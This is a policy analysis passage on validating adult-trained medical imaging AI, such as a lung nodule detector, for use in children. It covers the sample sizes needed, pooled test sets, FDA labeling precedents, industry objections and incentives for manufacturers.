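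Hospital testing can find problems that a national test misses, such as a detector that fails on one hospital's low-dose scans. In 2026, ACR's Council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. In the draft sent to the Council, ACR advised hospitals to test an adult tool on children's data before using it off-label in children, and to state which age groups the test included. A hospital that treats all ages but chooses an adult-only tool would record its reasons and its plan for the patients left out. Hospitals would also consider rules for taking a tool offline if its performance in children fell sharply. The approved wording may differ from the draft, and ACR's practice parameters are not legally binding.

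The radiology societies suggest that a hospital begin by testing the software on old scans or in a silent trial, in which it reads current scans but does not affect care. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie and colleagues add that hospitals should share the results in a registry, and they want clear rules on how much testing a hospital must do before it uses an adult tool on children.

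Sharing matters because most hospitals have too few sick children. A general hospital that scans 100 children's chests a year and finds nodules in five would need four years to collect 20 affected children. If 1,000 hospitals each spent 40 hours preparing scans, they would also spend a total of 40,000 hours on much the same question. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has urged FDA to keep the evaluation and monitoring burden on users low. Small hospitals would find the work hardest because they have the fewest children to test and the fewest specialists to check the results.

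### How many children a test needs

For a sensitivity near 90%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points is a reasonable target. The usual formula for the number of affected patients is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, the result is 138.3, so the test needs 139 children with the condition. If 2% of the children scanned have it, the developer must go through 139 / 0.02 = 6,950 children to find them. That is for one age band. Four bands would take 556 affected children out of 27,800.

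| Affected children | Detected | 95% confidence interval | Children scanned, if 2% are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 1,000 |
| 60 | 54 | 80% to 95% | 3,000 |
| 139 | 125 | 84% to 94% | 6,950 |

If the detector found nodules in 18 of 20 affected children, it might be excellent or might miss three nodules in ten. A test of 20 children can still expose a serious failure. If the detector found nodules in only 10 of them, the interval would run from about 30% to 70%, and even 70% is far below its sensitivity in adults. A regulator could therefore require a small test of every product, and a large test only when the maker wants to claim that the product works in children.

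Experts do not have to label all 6,950 scans either, because a hospital can search its radiology reports for children with nodules and add a sample of children without them. But this favors obvious cases, since the search cannot find nodules that the radiologist missed.

Nodules raise another difficulty, because one child can have many. The MONAI test included 288 nodules, well above 139, but they came from only 59 patients, or about 4.9 each. If all of a child's nodules are tiny, the detector will tend to miss them together, so each extra nodule from the same child adds less information. Suppose the correlation between results in the same child is 0.2. The 288 nodules are then worth about

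288 / (1 + (4.9 − 1) × 0.2) = 162

independent ones. That is still enough for one age band, but not for several.

Rare diseases are much harder to test for. If a lung disease affects one newborn in 10,000, the United States, with about 3.6 million births a year, would have about 360 cases a year. A test that needs 139 cases would require more than a third of them. A hospital that sees four cases a year would need 35 years to collect that many, but four such hospitals with ten years of stored x-rays would have 160. Pooling old records can therefore make a test feasible when it could not be done by recruiting new patients.

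If the disease affected one newborn in a million, even a national pool would take 39 years to reach 139 cases. A regulator would then have to waive the test or accept a very uncertain result. Printing "detected 18 of 20" instead of "90%" would at least show doctors how few cases the result is based on.

A pooled test set would also include more kinds of scanner than one hospital has, and all makers could share its cost. Suppose it contained 139 affected and 139 unaffected children in each of four age bands, and three experts spent 15 minutes each on every scan. The labeling would take 834 hours, or about 42 hours per maker if 20 makers shared it.

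The main danger is that makers might adjust their products to suit the test. An independent body could prevent this by keeping the scans secret, running each product itself and returning only the totals. It would also have to add new scans regularly, or the set would stop resembling the scans seen in current practice.

The radiology societies want national and international organizations to oversee open registries of scans for rare diseases. Amit Gupta of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences and colleagues also recommend shared registries, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* (2026). For training, they suggest federated learning, in which hospitals improve a shared model without sending their scans anywhere. An open registry suits training better than testing, because a model can't be fairly tested on scans it was trained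 on.

### "Not indicated for pediatric use"

R. Brandon Hunter, Kolaleh Eskandanian and Chester Koh, the device specialists who wrote for Baylor College of Medicine, support disclosure but raise the main objection to a rule requiring it. In a 2026 commentary that Craven quotes, they warn that such rules, without support, "risk converting passive omission of pediatrics into active exclusion".

They argue partly that including children in the labeling seems to lead to a longer review and requests for more evidence. The evidence for longer reviews is weak, but their argument does not depend on it, because any test in children costs more than printing "not indicated for pediatric use".

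One reply is that an honest exclusion still helps doctors. The indications of most AI devices do not mention age, so the nine-year-old's doctor might reasonably assume that the nodule detector suits everyone. An explicit exclusion makes the detector no worse, and the doctor then knows that the use is off-label and can ask the radiologist to search the scan without relying on the software.

Excluding young patients has a downside when a tool works for them. Excluding children from the nodule detector would protect them, but excluding teenagers from AI-Thyroid, which performed about as well in them as in adults, could deprive them of a useful second opinion. Before a tool is tested in young patients, its maker and the hospital cannot tell whether it works for them.

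Drug companies faced the same choice after FDA's 1994 labeling rule. They had to review the evidence they already held, add whatever it supported to the labeling, and otherwise print "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." FDA received proposed changes for about 430 of the thousands of products on the market.

| What the company proposed | Share of the 430 |
|---|---|
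| Adequate information for all relevant pediatric ages | About 15% (65 products) |
| Adequate information for some of those ages | About 8% (35 products) |
| No significant improvement | About 75% |

More than half of the proposals only added the disclaimer, so Hunter and colleagues are probably right about what many AI companies would do if a disclaimer were enough to comply. But the rule also produced useful labeling for about 100 products without requiring new studies, because the companies already had the data. Disclosure could do the same for AI, since some makers whose public documents leave pediatric testing unclear probably have unpublished results.

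The later record on waivers and deferrals supports part of the reply. If the FDA waives studies because a drug looks unsafe or ineffective in children, the labeling must include that reason, so that kind of exclusion is informative. A deferral often is not, because doctors can wait years for the better evidence it is supposed to produce. The nine-year-old's doctor would find "tested in 60 children and missed half of their nodules" far more useful than "not indicated" or "results expected in 2029".

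ACR has proposed a statement that would do this. According to *Ethical considerations in AI for child health*, it would cover authorization for use in children and describe the evidence for and against such use. A maker with no evidence could still comply simply by admitting that it had none, so the statement would inform doctors, but only a duty to test would produce new tests.

### The industry's case for lighter rules

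Device makers object to new requirements before sale mainly because they think the evidence they must provide should depend on a device's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers among many other businesses, warns in comments to FDA about generative AI that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. RAPS reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, criticize FDA's draft guidance on AI devices for treating simple and complex products alike. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, others argue that FDA's existing rules work well and that human involvement should be a reason for lighter oversight.

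These general arguments about device rules apply to testing in children more strongly for some tools than for others. Proportionality is a good reason not to require tests on 139 affected newborns for a tool that measures organs for a radiologist to check, but a poor reason to exempt software that decides which patients need further tests. Gupta and colleagues note that one system for sorting chest x-rays, trained on adults, had a sensitivity as low as 19% for tuberculosis in children. In a clinic with no radiologist, a case it missed might go untreated.

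The warning about delay is a stronger objection to requiring tests in children than it first appears. If a test in children held up the nodule detector for a year, adults would spend that year without a tool that finds 95% of their nodules, and children would gain only the knowledge that it does not work for them. This favors letting the maker sell to adults while it finishes the pediatric test, provided that the software is not used on children's scans until then. The drug record suggests that the maker would then be slow to finish, but children would not be exposed to an untested product in the meantime.

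The Chamber also argues that abrupt lines between risk categories lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The same would happen with age. If a rule applied only to products labeled for children, the easiest way to avoid it would be to label a product "18 and over", as Hunter and colleagues predict. The industry's own argument therefore supports basing the rule on whether hospitals are likely to use the product on children rather than on its label.

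Hospitals have raised similar concerns about cost. The AHA has suggested that the FDA could streamline clearance for makers that submit detailed plans for monitoring after release, according to the trade magazine 24x7. To protect children, such a plan would need to include a minimum number of pediatric cases. Otherwise, monitoring could continue for years with results only from adults.

### Support for makers and hospitals

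Besides simpler validation and incentives, Hunter and colleagues want the FDA to accept smaller samples and data from routine care. Smaller samples would reduce costs but produce wide intervals like those in the table above. Data from routine care would avoid such wide intervals if enough hospitals contributed.

Some companies can already get help from five Pediatric Device Consortia, which FDA supports. The consortia advise developers on engineering, regulation and business, and provide early funding. The one led by Hunter and colleagues has supported more than 250 device innovators in 31 states, who later raised over $327 million. Some of them would probably have raised money anyway, and the total does not show how many products reached children. Zapotoczny and colleagues propose using the consortia to set up device trial units at children's hospitals. Such a unit could assemble the scans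 and run the test for a nodule detector, and the next maker could use the same staff.

Zapotoczny and colleagues also want public money for shared pediatric datasets that link records without exposing patients' identities. According to Cincinnati Children's, Erdman's group also wants children's hospitals to build public datasets together and record each patient's age. It wants developers and health systems to require evidence from children before clinical use, especially in emergency care, heart disease and cancer. Funders and journals could help without a new law by refusing to fund or publish studies that do not report ages. That would improve research sooner than products, since a company can sell a device without publishing a paper about it.

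ACR asks for research funding and for extra FDA resources for clearing pediatric AI. Fee relief is another option. In the 1990s, Congress abolished FDA's fees for applications to add pediatric information to a drug's labeling. A similar waiver for makers that extend an adult device to children would be simple to introduce, but it would not cover the cost of testing.

Vouchers for faster review are less promising. FDA told Congress's auditors that its voucher program for rare childhood diseases should not continue, according to Pink Sheet's *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized*. The agency cited the workload and a lack of evidence that vouchers had led to new treatments, though the auditors thought it was too early to judge. Congress has since renewed the program. For most AI devices, a voucher would also save little time. If it cut a 510(k) review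 from the median of 134 days to 90, a product with sales of $5 million a year would gain about $600,000 in earlier sales. Most AI device companies have only one product on the market, so they might have no use for a voucher unless they could sell it.

Any reward also needs to depend on which children the maker tests. In 1998 FDA predicted that the exclusivity reward for drugs would do least for newborns, infants and young children, because studies in them are harder and cost more. A flat payment for "pediatric results" would lead the nodule detector's maker to test only teenagers. Separate payments for each age band, with the largest for the youngest children, would avoid this.

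The most practical support for software may be the predetermined change control plan, in which FDA and a maker agree on updates in advance. Zapotoczny and colleagues would add specific commitments to collect data on children after release. AdvaMed also wants FDA to use change plans more widely, so both pediatric researchers and the industry might support this reform.

For the nodule detector, the plan could allow the maker to retrain the software on children's scans and extend the labeling one age band at a time. The maker would have to show, on a secret pooled test set, that the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity was above 80% in that band and that sensitivity in adults had not fallen. Detecting 125 of 139 affected children would pass because the interval starts at 84%. Detecting 18 of 20 is also about 90%, but it would fail because the smaller sample puts the lower end of the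 interval below 80%. Such a plan would permit but not require the maker to add children, so FDA would have to set a deadline and bar the detector's use on children's scans until the maker met the standard.
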